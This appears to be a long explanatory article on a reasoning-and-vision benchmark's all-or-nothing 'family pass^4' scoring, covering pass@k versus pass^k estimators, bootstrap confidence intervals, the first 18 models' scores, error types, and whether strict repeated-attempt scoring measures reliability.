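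Even then, outsiders could not check whether a private variant is ambiguous, whether it is harder than its seed or whether its official answer is right, and they could not repeat the full test to confirm a score. They can inspect the 112 public prompts, which tell them something about the private ones. If they checked all 112 and found no wrong official answers, they could be about 95% confident that no more than a dozen of the 432 private prompts had a wrong answer, provided that the public prompts are representative and any errors are scattered at random. It is harder to estimate how many variants are harder than their seeds, because people may disagree about whether two prompts are equally difficult.

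### Replacing the questions

The exam will become less useful as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra already passes all but about 10 of the 136 families, so the current questions leave little room to measure further progress by the best models. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the exam together with a Kaggle contest for new questions. According to Rojas, DeepMind expects the winning entries to help shape later versions.

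A public contest can draw on the experience of many more people than DeepMind has on its team, and it may find mistakes that haven't gone viral. But entrants will test their ideas on the models they can use cheaply, so the entries may expose the weaknesses of those models more than those of other models. Rewarding questions that make models fail also tempts people to write trick questions. DeepMind would need to check the entries as carefully as it checked its own seeds.

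The entries can't be as secret as the private prompts, because each entrant knows the question and has probably already typed it into several companies' chatbots. It is safest to treat a good entry as a clue to a weakness, as DeepMind's team did with the posts from X and Reddit, and to write a new private family of prompts that tests the same skill.

New questions will also make it harder to follow progress over time. If the best model scores 92% on this version and its successor scores 85% on the next one, the successor may be less reliable, or the new questions may be harder. DeepMind could find out which by giving the new version to some of the old models, as long as their developers still offer them.

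## How the score is calculated

The exam's main score, family pass^4, starts from a model's chance of answering a single prompt correctly. Call that chance p, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next. The basic measures are then:

- pass@1 is p.
- pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The model fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, and otherwise it succeeds at least once.
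- pass^k is p^k, because the model has to succeed every time.

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k are the same. They move apart quickly as k grows, as these figures for a model that is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9) show:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 16 | practically 100% | 18.5% |

A family requires 16 correct answers, so a model with this accuracy on every prompt would answer fewer than one in five families without a mistake.

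A tester has to apply the formulas to each prompt separately before averaging the results. A model that always gets the same three-quarters of the prompts right has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 75%. A model that has a 75% chance of getting each prompt right has the same average accuracy, but its pass@4 is 99.6% and its pass^4 is 32%.

### Where pass@k and pass^k came from

Pass@k comes from tests of models that write computer programs. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on such tests, traces it to 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues, who counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k programs passed all the checks. The result depended heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues made it steadier in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) by having the model write more than k programs for each problem and calculating pass@k from the number that worked.

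A lenient measure makes sense for programming because automated checks can pick out the one program that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024; τ is the Greek letter tau) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have no such checks. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records, and has to follow a written company policy. The agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages gave the customer the necessary information.

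GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With a 61% chance of completing each task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

In 2025, Barres and colleagues followed with τ²-bench. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents, explains that τ²-bench added a telecom setting in which the customer can also use tools. This is closer to real technical support, where the agent may have to talk someone through changing a setting on their own phone. Kelly and colleagues cite both benchmarks as among the few that measure consistency over repeated runs.

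Current agents still show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims, 20 times each. On single attempts, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time and Kimi-K3 57.4%. When all 20 attempts had to succeed, Opus 5 scored 47.5% and Kimi-K3 17.6%, widening the gap from nine points to 30. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%.

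### Estimating four in a row from six attempts

Nobody can observe p directly. DeepMind has six rollouts for each prompt, of which some number, c, are correct. Yao and colleagues give the standard way to estimate pass^4 from such data:

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

Here C(6,4) is the number of ways to choose four rollouts from six, which is 15, and C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four from the correct ones. The estimate is the share of possible groups of four that contain no mistake. If five of the six rollouts are correct, five of the 15 groups contain no mistake, so the estimate is 1/3.

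There is a tempting shortcut, which is to take the observed success rate and raise it to the fourth power. It gives noticeably higher numbers:

| Correct rollouts out of six | Standard estimate of pass^4 | Shortcut, (c/6)^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/3 (0.33) | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1/15 (0.07) | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 |

So it isn't enough for a model to get any four of the six rollouts right, which earns only 1/15 of the credit.

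The standard estimate can look harsh because it is zero for a model with three correct answers out of six, even though that model has some chance of getting four in a row. But the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out on average. For a model with p = 0.9, the standard estimate averages 65.6%, which is exactly p^4, while the shortcut averages 72.3%.

The shortcut is too high on average because good luck raises it more than bad luck lowers it. If a model's true success rate is 80%, its pass^4 is 41%. A lucky sample with 90% right would give an estimate of 66%, 25 points too high, while an equally unlucky sample with 70% right would give 24%, only 17 points too low. For pass@k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that the equivalent shortcut consistently gives too low a figure.

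*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) compared several estimates on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, using 80 attempts at each question as the reference. The paper recommends the standard estimate whenever there are at least k attempts, as there are here. For a prompt with p = 0.9, the standard estimate's typical error is about a fifth smaller with six attempts than with four.

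The standard estimate doesn't work for streaks longer than the number of attempts. For example, a company might want to know how often a model would get the same task right 60 times in a row, but six attempts contain no groups of 60. To estimate these longer streaks, Tironi and colleagues first estimate how success rates vary across all the questions. With ten attempts per question and a streak length (k) of 60, their method was off by about 5 points on average, compared with 12 for the shortcut.

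The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, a point *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) makes about coding tests. If a company's servers saved a reply and sent it again whenever the same prompt arrived, six rollouts would contain only one real attempt, and an erratic model would look perfectly consistent.

### From four prompts to one family

DeepMind must be giving families partial credit and averaging it to get the main score, although Faisal and Rojas describe the score as if each family simply passed or failed. With 136 families, passing 125 would give 91.9% and passing 126 would give 92.6%, so pass-or-fail scoring can't produce GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. It also can't produce the 80.5%, 73.7% and 18.6% that Faisal reports for other models.

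The standard estimate would produce such fractions, and DeepMind probably uses it, because Kelly and colleagues say they built their measures on the work of Yao and colleagues. The natural way to combine the four prompts is to multiply their estimates. For example, if a model gets 6, 6, 5 and 5 rollouts right on the four prompts of a family, its credit is 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The model would therefore earn 11% of the credit for 22 correct answers out of 24, compared with 23% under the shortcut.

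Multiplication gives exactly the same result as the 16-answer rule. There are 15 ways to choose four rollouts for each prompt, so there are 15^4, or 50,625, ways to choose a set of 16 answers with four from each prompt. In the example, 5,625 of those sets, again 1/9, contain no mistakes.

Multiplying unbiased estimates gives an unbiased result when the estimates come from independent batches of attempts. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a paper on debugging tools, proves this for a similar measure, the chance that at least one of several agents solves a problem. The same reasoning applies here because each prompt in a family has its own six rollouts.

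The first mistake in a family lowers the score far more than any later one. One wrong answer out of 24 cuts the family's credit from 1 to 1/3 and lowers the model's overall score by about half a percentage point. A second wrong answer on the same prompt lowers it by another 0.2 points, and a third by only 0.05. After that, the family's credit is zero and further mistakes don't lower the score.

The total number of mistakes therefore matters less than how they are spread across families. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so it gave about 72 wrong answers in 3,264 rollouts. If those had fallen in 72 different families, its score would have been about 65%. To score 92.4%, it must have made all its mistakes in 11 to 15 families, averaging five to seven in each, and answered correctly all 24 times on each of the other 121 or more.

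Astra's score of 92.4% is the average chance that it would get 16 out of 16 on a family. This isn't quite the same as the share of families on which it got every answer right, which Faisal calls a clean sweep. The two figures are close if a model is either nearly always right or often wrong on each family, but they can be far apart if it is erratic. A model with a 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get 24 out of 24 on only 8% of families, but its score would be 18.5%.

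### The Family Reliability Gap

Kelly and colleagues compare family pass^4 with a lenient counterpart, family pass@4, and call the difference the Family Reliability Gap:

Family Reliability Gap = family pass@4 − family pass^4

Astra's family pass@4 is 100%, so its gap is 7.6 percentage points. Across all 18 models, the gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

What the gap means depends on what counts as success in family pass@4. Faisal describes it as solving a family "at least once", which could mean that the model gets each of the four prompts right at least once in four attempts, or that it gets at least one right answer anywhere among the 16. The choice makes a large difference for some kinds of model:

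| Model | Family pass^4 | Gap if every prompt needs a success | Gap if one success anywhere is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right three times in four on every prompt | 1% | 97 points | 99 points |
| Always right on three prompts, always wrong on the fourth | 0% | 0 points | 100 points |
| Guesses at random among five answers | 0% | 12 points | 97 points |

If the model must succeed at least once on each of the four prompts, a large gap means that it can answer all of them but does so erratically. If one success on any prompt is enough, a large gap could also come from a model that can't answer some of the prompts or is only guessing.

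The scores suggest that DeepMind uses the more lenient rule. The top five models all have a family pass@4 of 100%. Under the stricter rule, each model would have had to answer each of the 544 prompts correctly at least once in six tries. That is possible but would be surprising, because most mistakes on the exam are visual and a model may well misread the same picture the same way every time. The weaker models' scores make the stricter rule even less plausible. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues plotted, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest family pass@4 was 98.5%, although the lowest family pass^4 was 18.6%.

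If the lenient rule is correct, a family pass@4 near 100% is weak evidence of ability, because the random guesser in the table would score 97%.

Under either rule, the gap adds almost no information beyond the main score. Rojas reports that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% on the lenient measure, so their gaps nearly equal 100% minus family pass^4. A ranking from largest gap to smallest would nearly reverse the main ranking.

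Kelly and colleagues also measure pass@4 and pass^4 for single prompts. Comparing these two scores better distinguishes inconsistency from a lack of ability. A prompt that a model never gets right scores zero on both, so it adds nothing to the difference between them. Guessing can still inflate pass@4, but much less than when a model has 16 chances.

### How precise the scores are

A model's score would have been somewhat different if DeepMind had written 136 other families of the same kind. DeepMind published a 95% confidence interval with each score to show how much it could vary. According to Rojas, DeepMind calculated the intervals using a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, clustered by family.

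A bootstrap uses the existing families as a stand-in for all the families that DeepMind might have written. A computer draws 136 families at random from the 136 in the exam, returning each one to the pool before the next draw. Some families come up several times, and about 50 don't come up at all. The computer averages the model's credit over the families drawn, then repeats the process until it has 10,000 scores. The interval is usually the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores.

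Clustering by family means that the four prompts of a family are always drawn together. They test the same skill with the same logic, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Drawing the 544 prompts separately would treat them as independent and make the results look more precise than they are. If a model always passed or failed all four prompts of a family together, the correct interval for its average accuracy would be twice as wide as the one from separate prompts. Li and colleagues likewise kept all 20 attempts at each of their business tasks together when they resampled.

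A standard formula for percentages gives a rough 95% confidence interval for each score. For Astra, which scored 92.4% across 136 families, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.924 × 0.076 / 136), or about 4.5 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 88% to 97%. The margin is about 6.7 points for a score of 80.5% and 7.4 points for 73.7%. The formula assumes that a model either passes or fails each family. Scores that include partial credit vary less, so the real intervals should be a little narrower, especially for erratic models.

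Halving these margins would take four times as many families, or 544. More rollouts per prompt would help less, and they wouldn't help at all with a model that always passes some families and always fails the rest. Tironi and colleagues faced the same limit with AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. With five attempts at each problem, their intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, because 30 problems are too few to estimate a model's general ability precisely.

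Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ by more than chance would explain. All the models were tested on the same families, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and much of the uncertainty cancels out in a comparison. The better test is to subtract one model's credit from the other's on each family and bootstrap the differences.

The bootstrap fails for a score of exactly 100%, such as the top five models' family pass@4. If a model has full credit on every family, every resample also gives 100%, so the interval has zero width. But a model with a true rate of 98% would still get full credit on all 136 families about 6% of the time.

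## What the first 18 models scored

None of the 18 models got through the exam without mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came closest, with 97.8% of single attempts correct and a main score of 92.4%. This table combines the scores that Faisal reports with estimates for three models:

| Place | Model | Company | Correct on a single attempt | Main score (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% |
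| 2 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 97.3% | 85–92% (estimate) |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% | 82–88% (estimate) |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 96–97% (estimate) | 80.5% |
| 6 or lower | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | | 73.7% |
| 18 | Weakest model | Google, OpenAI or Anthropic | | 18.6% |

The estimates are based on figures for the top five models as a group. Kelly and colleagues report that these models averaged 85.8% on the main score (Rojas gives 85.6%) and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Carbon, at 80.5%, is therefore fifth, and the three models between it and Astra must average about 85.4%. Rojas places Sol second and Neon third, which limits what each can have scored. Neither Faisal nor Rojas names the fourth-place model.

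The ranking was stable in the days after the launch. On November 28, Faisal found the live leaderboard in the same order as the launch report, and on December 4, Rojas listed the same top three.

### From nearly equal to far apart

The top five models span 12 points on the main score but are nearly tied on the usual measures. They were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%.

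The contrast is larger among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues plotted, whose lenient scores differ by at most 1.5 points but whose main scores differ by almost 74. The weakest model presumably has the widest Family Reliability Gap, 80.1 points.

The weakest model scored 18.6%, which is about what a model would score if it got each prompt right 90% of the time. Its real accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in certain families, which raises the main score for a given number of mistakes. Even so, the model may well answer most of the elementary questions correctly.

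The main score also provides information about the top models that average accuracy doesn't. Carbon gave at most about twice as many wrong answers as Astra, but it lost 2.6 times as much credit. Its mistakes must have been spread over more families, with fewer in each, so that each mistake lost it more credit.

### Which differences are larger than chance

With 136 families, the rough 95% confidence intervals are 88% to 97% for Astra, 74% to 87% for Carbon, 66% to 81% for Fable and 12% to 25% for the weakest model. Astra's lead over the other three is therefore probably not due to which questions DeepMind happened to write.

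Astra's lead over Sol is much less secure. On single attempts, Astra gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264 and Sol about 88. Astra made five to seven mistakes in each family where it made any, so two or three families could account for the 16-answer difference. Sol might easily come first on a new set of 136 families.

The same caution applies to Google's models. Carbon, the flagship, surprisingly finished between one and seven points behind Neon on the main score. But chance could produce a gap of up to about nine points if each model's score varied independently.

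Carbon scored 6.8 points higher than Fable, a gap of about nine families. Whether that gap could be luck depends on how many failures the two models share. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model either passes or fails a family, so that Carbon fails about 27 of the 136 and Fable about 36. If their failures were unrelated, they would get different results on about 48 families, and a net difference of nine could easily be luck. If Fable also failed at least 20 of the 27 that Carbon failed, they would get different results on about 22 families or fewer, and Carbon's lead would be hard to explain by chance. Some overlap is likely, because a blurry picture or a confusing instruction should make a family harder for both models.

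These calculations account only for chance in which questions are in the exam, not for possible bias from the calibration panel or the choice of reasoning settings.

### How Astra's mistakes cluster

Astra made all its mistakes in 11 to 15 families. With the same 2.2% chance of a mistake on every attempt at every prompt, its main score would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. If it had always failed three families and made no other mistakes, the score would have been 97.8%.

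The actual score, 92.4%, is closer to the second figure, but Astra's family pass@4 of 100% means that it gave at least one right answer in every family.

Within the troublesome families, the mistakes could still follow very different patterns. Here are two imaginary models that would get almost the same results as Astra:

| | Model with blind spots | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Where it goes wrong | Always wrong on 12 prompts, in 10 families | Right 71% of the time on every prompt in about 10 families |
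| Correct on a single attempt | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Main score | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| pass@4 for single prompts | 97.8% | practically 100% |
| pass^4 for single prompts | 97.8% | 94.3% |
| Effect of asking five times and taking the majority answer | None | Removes about half the mistakes |

Astra's two headline scores can't show which of these it resembles more, but its scores for single prompts would.

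Blind spots, the prompts a model always fails, can't fully explain Carbon's score. Carbon was among the top five, so it got at most about 4.5% of single attempts wrong, allowing for rounding. If all those mistakes were on blind spots, and no family had more than one, Carbon would lose the credit for 18% of families. It lost 19.5% of the credit, so it must have got at least some prompts right on some attempts and wrong on others. Repeating a question should therefore help Carbon at least occasionally.

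### What the models got wrong

Rojas gives a breakdown of the wrong answers from the technical report:

| Kind of mistake | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image | 31% |
| Miscounting distinct objects | 23% |
| Other mistakes of visual perception | 19% |
| Everything else | 27% |

Mistakes in following paths and in counting therefore account for more than half of all the wrong answers. A path question might ask which of several tangled cables leads to a lamp. The model has to follow one cable through every crossing, and a single slip takes it to the wrong plug. Counting is similar, since the model has to count every object exactly once. In both tasks a small perceptual error makes the whole answer wrong, and the exam gives no credit for being close.

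Because 58% of the prompts have images, part of the visual total reflects the mix of questions. The mix also makes it hard to say whether models are weaker at position than at counting, because the 31% and 23% depend on how many families test each skill. If twice as many families tested position as counting, the same percentages would mean that models were worse at counting.

The percentages may also describe weak models better than strong ones, whose wrong answers could have a noticeably different mix. If DeepMind pooled the wrong answers of all 18 models, the models that made the most mistakes had the most influence on the breakdown. A model that was right 90% of the time would contribute about 326 wrong answers, compared with Astra's 72.

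If Astra's mistakes have the same mix, about 53 of its 72 wrong answers were visual. Perfect vision would leave it with 19 wrong answers and raise its accuracy on single attempts from 97.8% to 99.4%. Removing all the non-visual mistakes instead would raise it only to 98.4%.

### Why extra reasoning helps less with images

In Kelly and colleagues' tests, extra reasoning produced far smaller gains on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks.

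A likely reason is how models process images. In a common design, a vision encoder divides the image into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers, which the language model uses alongside the text. If those numbers don't capture the faint steam above a mug, the model can't recover it by thinking for longer, because recounting the mugs and checking the addition rely on the same flawed information.

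Writing out its reasoning lets a model split one error-prone step into several easy ones. For example, a model asked to delete every third letter of a word may lose its place if it answers at once. If it first lists the letters and numbers them, it can identify which to delete and check the result against the original.

Reasoning should help with some image questions in the same way. In the neon-sign question, a model can write down the words it has read and then pick out the third letters. This should make it less likely to pick the wrong letter, but would help less if it mistakes a yellow letter for a white one.

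This difference may be one reason visual mistakes make up so much of the total. Suppose a model with little reasoning made 100 mistakes, half of them visual. If extra reasoning removed 65% of the other mistakes but only 5% of the visual ones, about 65 mistakes would remain. Visual mistakes would make up 73% of them, even though there were slightly fewer than before. So the 73% figure depends partly on how much reasoning the models did, and it could rise as models get better at text.

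Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news summary, cites a report by the technology site The Decoder that more computing time doesn't solve the problem. That is fair for the exam as a whole, because 73% of the wrong answers would remain even if extra reasoning removed every mistake that wasn't visual. A slower setting that allows more reasoning may still make a model much more reliable at following strict formatting rules, but it will probably help less with counting objects in photographs.

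### Whether people struggle with the same questions

Kelly and colleagues also compared the models' errors with how difficult people found the tasks. If models mostly fail where people do, the questions may be ambiguous or fiddly for anyone, but failures on tasks that people find effortless are more likely to come from something particular to the models.

Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8%, which suggests that on 50 of the seeds, one of the four raters answered wrongly. Astra made mistakes in at most 15 families, so it answered correctly all 24 times in at least 35 of the 50 families whose seed a rater got wrong.

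Astra's mistakes may still be related to human difficulty. If they were unrelated, four to six of the 11 to 15 families it had trouble with would be among the 50 by chance. Ten or more would suggest that something about those questions, such as an unclear picture, was hard for both people and models.

Four ratings are too few to measure how difficult any one seed is. The 50 seeds with one wrong answer may not be harder than the rest. If people had the same 87% chance of answering each candidate seed correctly, and DeepMind then dropped those that two or more raters got wrong, about 50 of the remaining 136 would still have one wrong answer. Comparing whole subcategories would be more informative. Constraint Satisfaction, for example, has 13 families, so its seeds have 52 human ratings, which is enough to show whether people find it much harder than the other skills.

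The ratings also allow a human comparison with the models' main scores. A person who had a 90.8% chance of getting each prompt right, and whose mistakes were random slips, would have a main score of about 21%, barely above the weakest model's 18.6% and far below Astra's 92.4%. Real people would probably do better than 21%, because their mistakes would cluster on the fiddlier questions, as Astra's do. They might also take more care if they knew that one slip would make them fail the whole family.

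## Whether all-or-nothing scoring measures reliability

Kelly and colleagues argue for strict scoring in roughly these steps:

1. Some uses of language models can tolerate almost no failures.
2. Average accuracy hides whether a model is dependable enough for those uses.
3. Unbroken success on easy tasks reveals it.
4. Benchmarks should therefore measure unbroken success, and not only what a model can do at its best.

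Sixteen correct answers in a row can rule out frequent mistakes but not rare ones, so the claim about what such a run shows is the weakest step in the argument.

### When one mistake is too many

Kelly and colleagues have in mind automated workflows, urgent tasks and tasks of critical importance. Long automated jobs are the clearest case, because every extra step is another chance to fail:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake | Steps until the chance falls to half |
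|---|---|---|
| 97% | 50% | 23 |
| 99% | 79% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them. In practice, mistakes may cluster, which would change how many jobs succeed even if accuracy on each step stayed at 97%. If 3% of jobs came with an unreadable scan that ruined every step, and the rest went perfectly, 97% of jobs would succeed. If no job ever had more than one mistake, only 31% would.

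Catching mistakes lets a model complete many more jobs. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten wrong answers, never rejects a right one, and makes the model redo a step until the answer passes. The model then completes about 93% of the 23-step jobs instead of half. Without a checker, if the model answers each step three times and goes with the majority, it completes about 94% of the jobs, but it has to generate three times as many answers.

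Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that single runs understate what models can do, because a user can collect several answers and keep the best. They studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks using an oracle, an imaginary judge that always picks the best answer. For some programming tasks, automated tests can pick the answer instead.

The best reply on DeepMind's behalf is that checking a model's answer to an easy task takes almost as much work as doing the task. For example, the only way to check a count of mugs is to count them again, and someone willing to do that doesn't need the model. Easy tasks are therefore worth giving to a model only if it gets them right without supervision.

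How much reliability a task needs also depends on whether someone reviews the answer before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant, but it should not issue refunds unsupervised. So some uses do tolerate almost no failures, but there are fewer of them than the compounding figures suggest.

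### Mistakes that voting can't fix

Voting moves a model toward its own most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found a case where the most common answer was wrong. They gave models a passage and asked which of two events happened second. Three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, named the first event in more than 85% of the examples, sometimes after working out the order correctly. If a model has an 85% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority vote of five answers raises that chance to 97%.

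They also found a mistake that voting might fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students among six-seat buses and got exactly 737, but rounded up to 738. It made the same mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. If it had a 20% chance of making this mistake on each such problem, a majority vote over five attempts would cut the error rate to 6%. But if it always rounded up on a fifth of the problems and never on the others, voting would change nothing. Only repeated attempts at the same problem could show which was the case.

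Memorized answers are another source of consistent mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known puzzles and on versions altered to make them trivial. Models did well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, making errors that reflected memorization of the originals. They failed even when they could solve a differently worded problem with the same logic.

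A consistent mistake can be easier to fix than a random one, though, because a single instruction may be enough. In *Grouping the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six programming tasks, five times each. The model passed five of the tasks every time and failed the sixth every time. The sixth task required a program to report whether an input was out of range or not a number. The model's program tried to store 70,000 in a format that only goes up to 65,535, and reported that 70,000 wasn't a number. After Andrikopoulos added a rule to read the number into a larger format first, the model passed all five times.

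A later model passed the same task once in five attempts without the rule. All four failures had the same cause, and the same rule fixed them, though the success rate alone made them look random. These samples are tiny, but they show that a success rate isn't always enough to identify what kind of problem a model has, so someone also has to read the wrong answers.

### What average accuracy hides

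If every prompt were equally hard for a model and its mistakes were independent, average accuracy would determine the strict score exactly. GPT-6.2 Astra's half-point lead over GPT-6.2 Sol on single attempts would grow to more than five points under the strict score, but random variation would grow by about the same factor, so the ranking would be no more certain.

The strict score adds information only because models find some prompts harder than others. Combined with average accuracy, it reflects how a model's mistakes are distributed, as Astra's clustered mistakes illustrate. The strict score alone is ambiguous. A score of 70% could come from a model that is slightly erratic everywhere, which would be right on 97.8% of single attempts, or from one that always fails 30% of families, which could be right on as few as 70%.

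Measuring consistency can change how people interpret progress. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested a weaker and a stronger model three times each on finding the causes of faults. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model. But the share solved on some runs and not others was 7% to 8%, compared with 32% to 36% for the weaker model. Most of the improvement was in consistency, which average accuracy alone could not have shown.

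Strict scoring hides most differences between bad results. Even with partial credit, a family with a few mistakes can score as low as one with no right answers. The score is therefore a poor way to track the progress of weak models. If a model improved from 50% to 80% accuracy on every prompt, its main score would rise only from about 0% to 3%.

Strict scoring can also reward a change that makes some answers worse. Suppose a developer lowers the temperature so the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. It might then always succeed on prompts it used to get right 90% of the time, and always fail on prompts it used to get right 40% of the time. The strict score rises on the first group and hardly falls on the second, where it was already close to zero. The change may be worthwhile overall, but retries and voting can no longer produce correct answers for the second group. Average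 accuracy on that group would fall from 40% to zero, which is a good reason to publish both scores.

### What 16 correct answers can show

A model that fails 17% of the time will still get 16 answers in a row right about once in 20 tries. So a perfect record on one family is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. DeepMind's six attempts at each prompt help somewhat, because 24 correct answers out of 24 lower the limit to 12%.

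Rarer failures need far longer tests:

| True failure rate | Chance that 16 attempts include a failure | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 95% | 17 |
| 5% | 56% | 59 |
| 1% | 15% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,995 |

Uses that tolerate almost no failures belong near the bottom of this table or well below it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A tester would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row to show that a model's failure rate was below one in 100,000.

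DeepMind could reply that the exam has 136 families, not one. But answers within a family have a lot in common, so they aren't independent tests. If each family counts as a single test, a model that answered correctly all 3,264 times could still fail 2.2% of similar families. If every answer were independent, the same record would mean that the model's failure rate was almost certainly below about one in 1,000.

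The exam can therefore show that a model is unreliable, but not that it is reliable enough for work where a failure would be serious. This still helps a buyer, who can rule out a model that often miscounts mugs without knowing exactly how safe the remaining candidates are. DeepMind also chose questions that had already caused mistakes, which makes weaknesses more likely to appear in a few attempts.

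Engineers can also find rare failures by making the conditions harsher. Broadwater (2026) adapted this idea from hardware stress testing, and repeats each prompt while varying the temperature and slightly changing the wording. This can reveal a weakness sooner, but it is harder to say how often the same failure would happen in normal use, because a model may go wrong at a high temperature in ways it never would at its usual setting.

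### How many attempts to require

The choice of k, the number of attempts at each prompt that must all succeed, can determine which model comes first. Here are two imaginary models:

| Required attempts at each prompt | Always passes 80% of families and always fails the rest | Right 98% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% |
| 8 | 80% | 52% |

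The slightly erratic model scores higher with one or two attempts, and the model with blind spots scores higher with four or more. Both rankings are valid because users have different needs. Someone who needs a single answer on an unfamiliar subject should prefer the erratic model, while a company that runs the same few tasks thousands of times should prefer the model with blind spots, if it can do those tasks.

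TAIRC's *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* describes a 2026 test that ran 16 models five times on each of 100 programming problems. A model's average success rate was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of problems it solved in all five runs, and some closely matched models swapped places in the ranking when the researchers switched from one measure to the other.

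Ideally, k would match the number of times in a row that a user needs the model to succeed. But that number is one for a person with a single question and thousands for a company that processes invoices, so no single k suits everyone. DeepMind could avoid this problem by publishing scores for several values of k. Its six attempts per prompt are enough to calculate the score for every k from one to six.

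How many attempts to collect is a separate decision that depends on what the tester wants to learn. For ranking models by average accuracy, two runs may be nearly enough. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) found that a second run removed about 83% of the cases where a single run ranked two models in the wrong order. Luck matters more when systems score similarly. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) recorded 30 trials of each of ten reasoning strategies, and the best beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

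Finding occasional failures takes more repetition. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated data science prompts about 100 times each and found patterns of instability that single runs missed. Asking each question in Humanity's First Exam 100 times would require 54,400 answers from each model, nearly 17 times as many as DeepMind collected.

Repeated attempts on one afternoon also can't show whether a model will behave the same way next week, after its developer updates it. *GardenBench* (2026) addresses this with a set of tests that costs less than $50 to run, so it can give the same models the same prompts at the same time every day.

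### People under the same rule

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8%. If their mistakes were random slips, their main score would be about 21%, though this second figure is only an illustration.

The average is a problem because it combines people with different accuracy. Suppose half of them are careful and right 99% of the time, while the other half hurry and are right 82.6% of the time, which still averages 90.8%. The careful half would get 16 out of 16 on 85% of families and the others on 5%, so the human score would be 45%, not the 21% expected if everyone were right 90.8% of the time.

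Memory would also make people look more consistent than they are if they made all four attempts in one sitting. A person who sees the same mug picture four times will remember their earlier answer and probably repeat it, right or wrong, whereas a model starts each attempt without any record of the last one. A fair trial would give the same people all four prompts of a family, with weeks between attempts.

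The 90.8% figure covers one attempt at each seed, so it doesn't come from a trial like that. SimpleBench, another test of questions that people find fairly easy, also tests models and people differently. According to Epoch AI, each model answers all 213 questions five times, whereas the human baseline of 84% comes from nine people who answered some of them.

Even if a proper trial showed that people do badly under the strict rule, the models' failures could still cause harm. Organizations already expect human mistakes and guard against them, such as by having a second person count the cash. A company that replaces both people with one model loses that protection. People can also often tell when they are unsure and check again, and the exam doesn't test whether models can do the same.

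### Other ways to measure reliability

Vendrow and colleagues also require a score of 100%, but across different questions rather than repeated attempts at the same ones. They took 15 older benchmarks that researchers considered nearly solved and gave each question to several leading models. When any model disagreed with the official answer, they inspected the question by hand. They corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous questions, and they call the revised versions platinum benchmarks.

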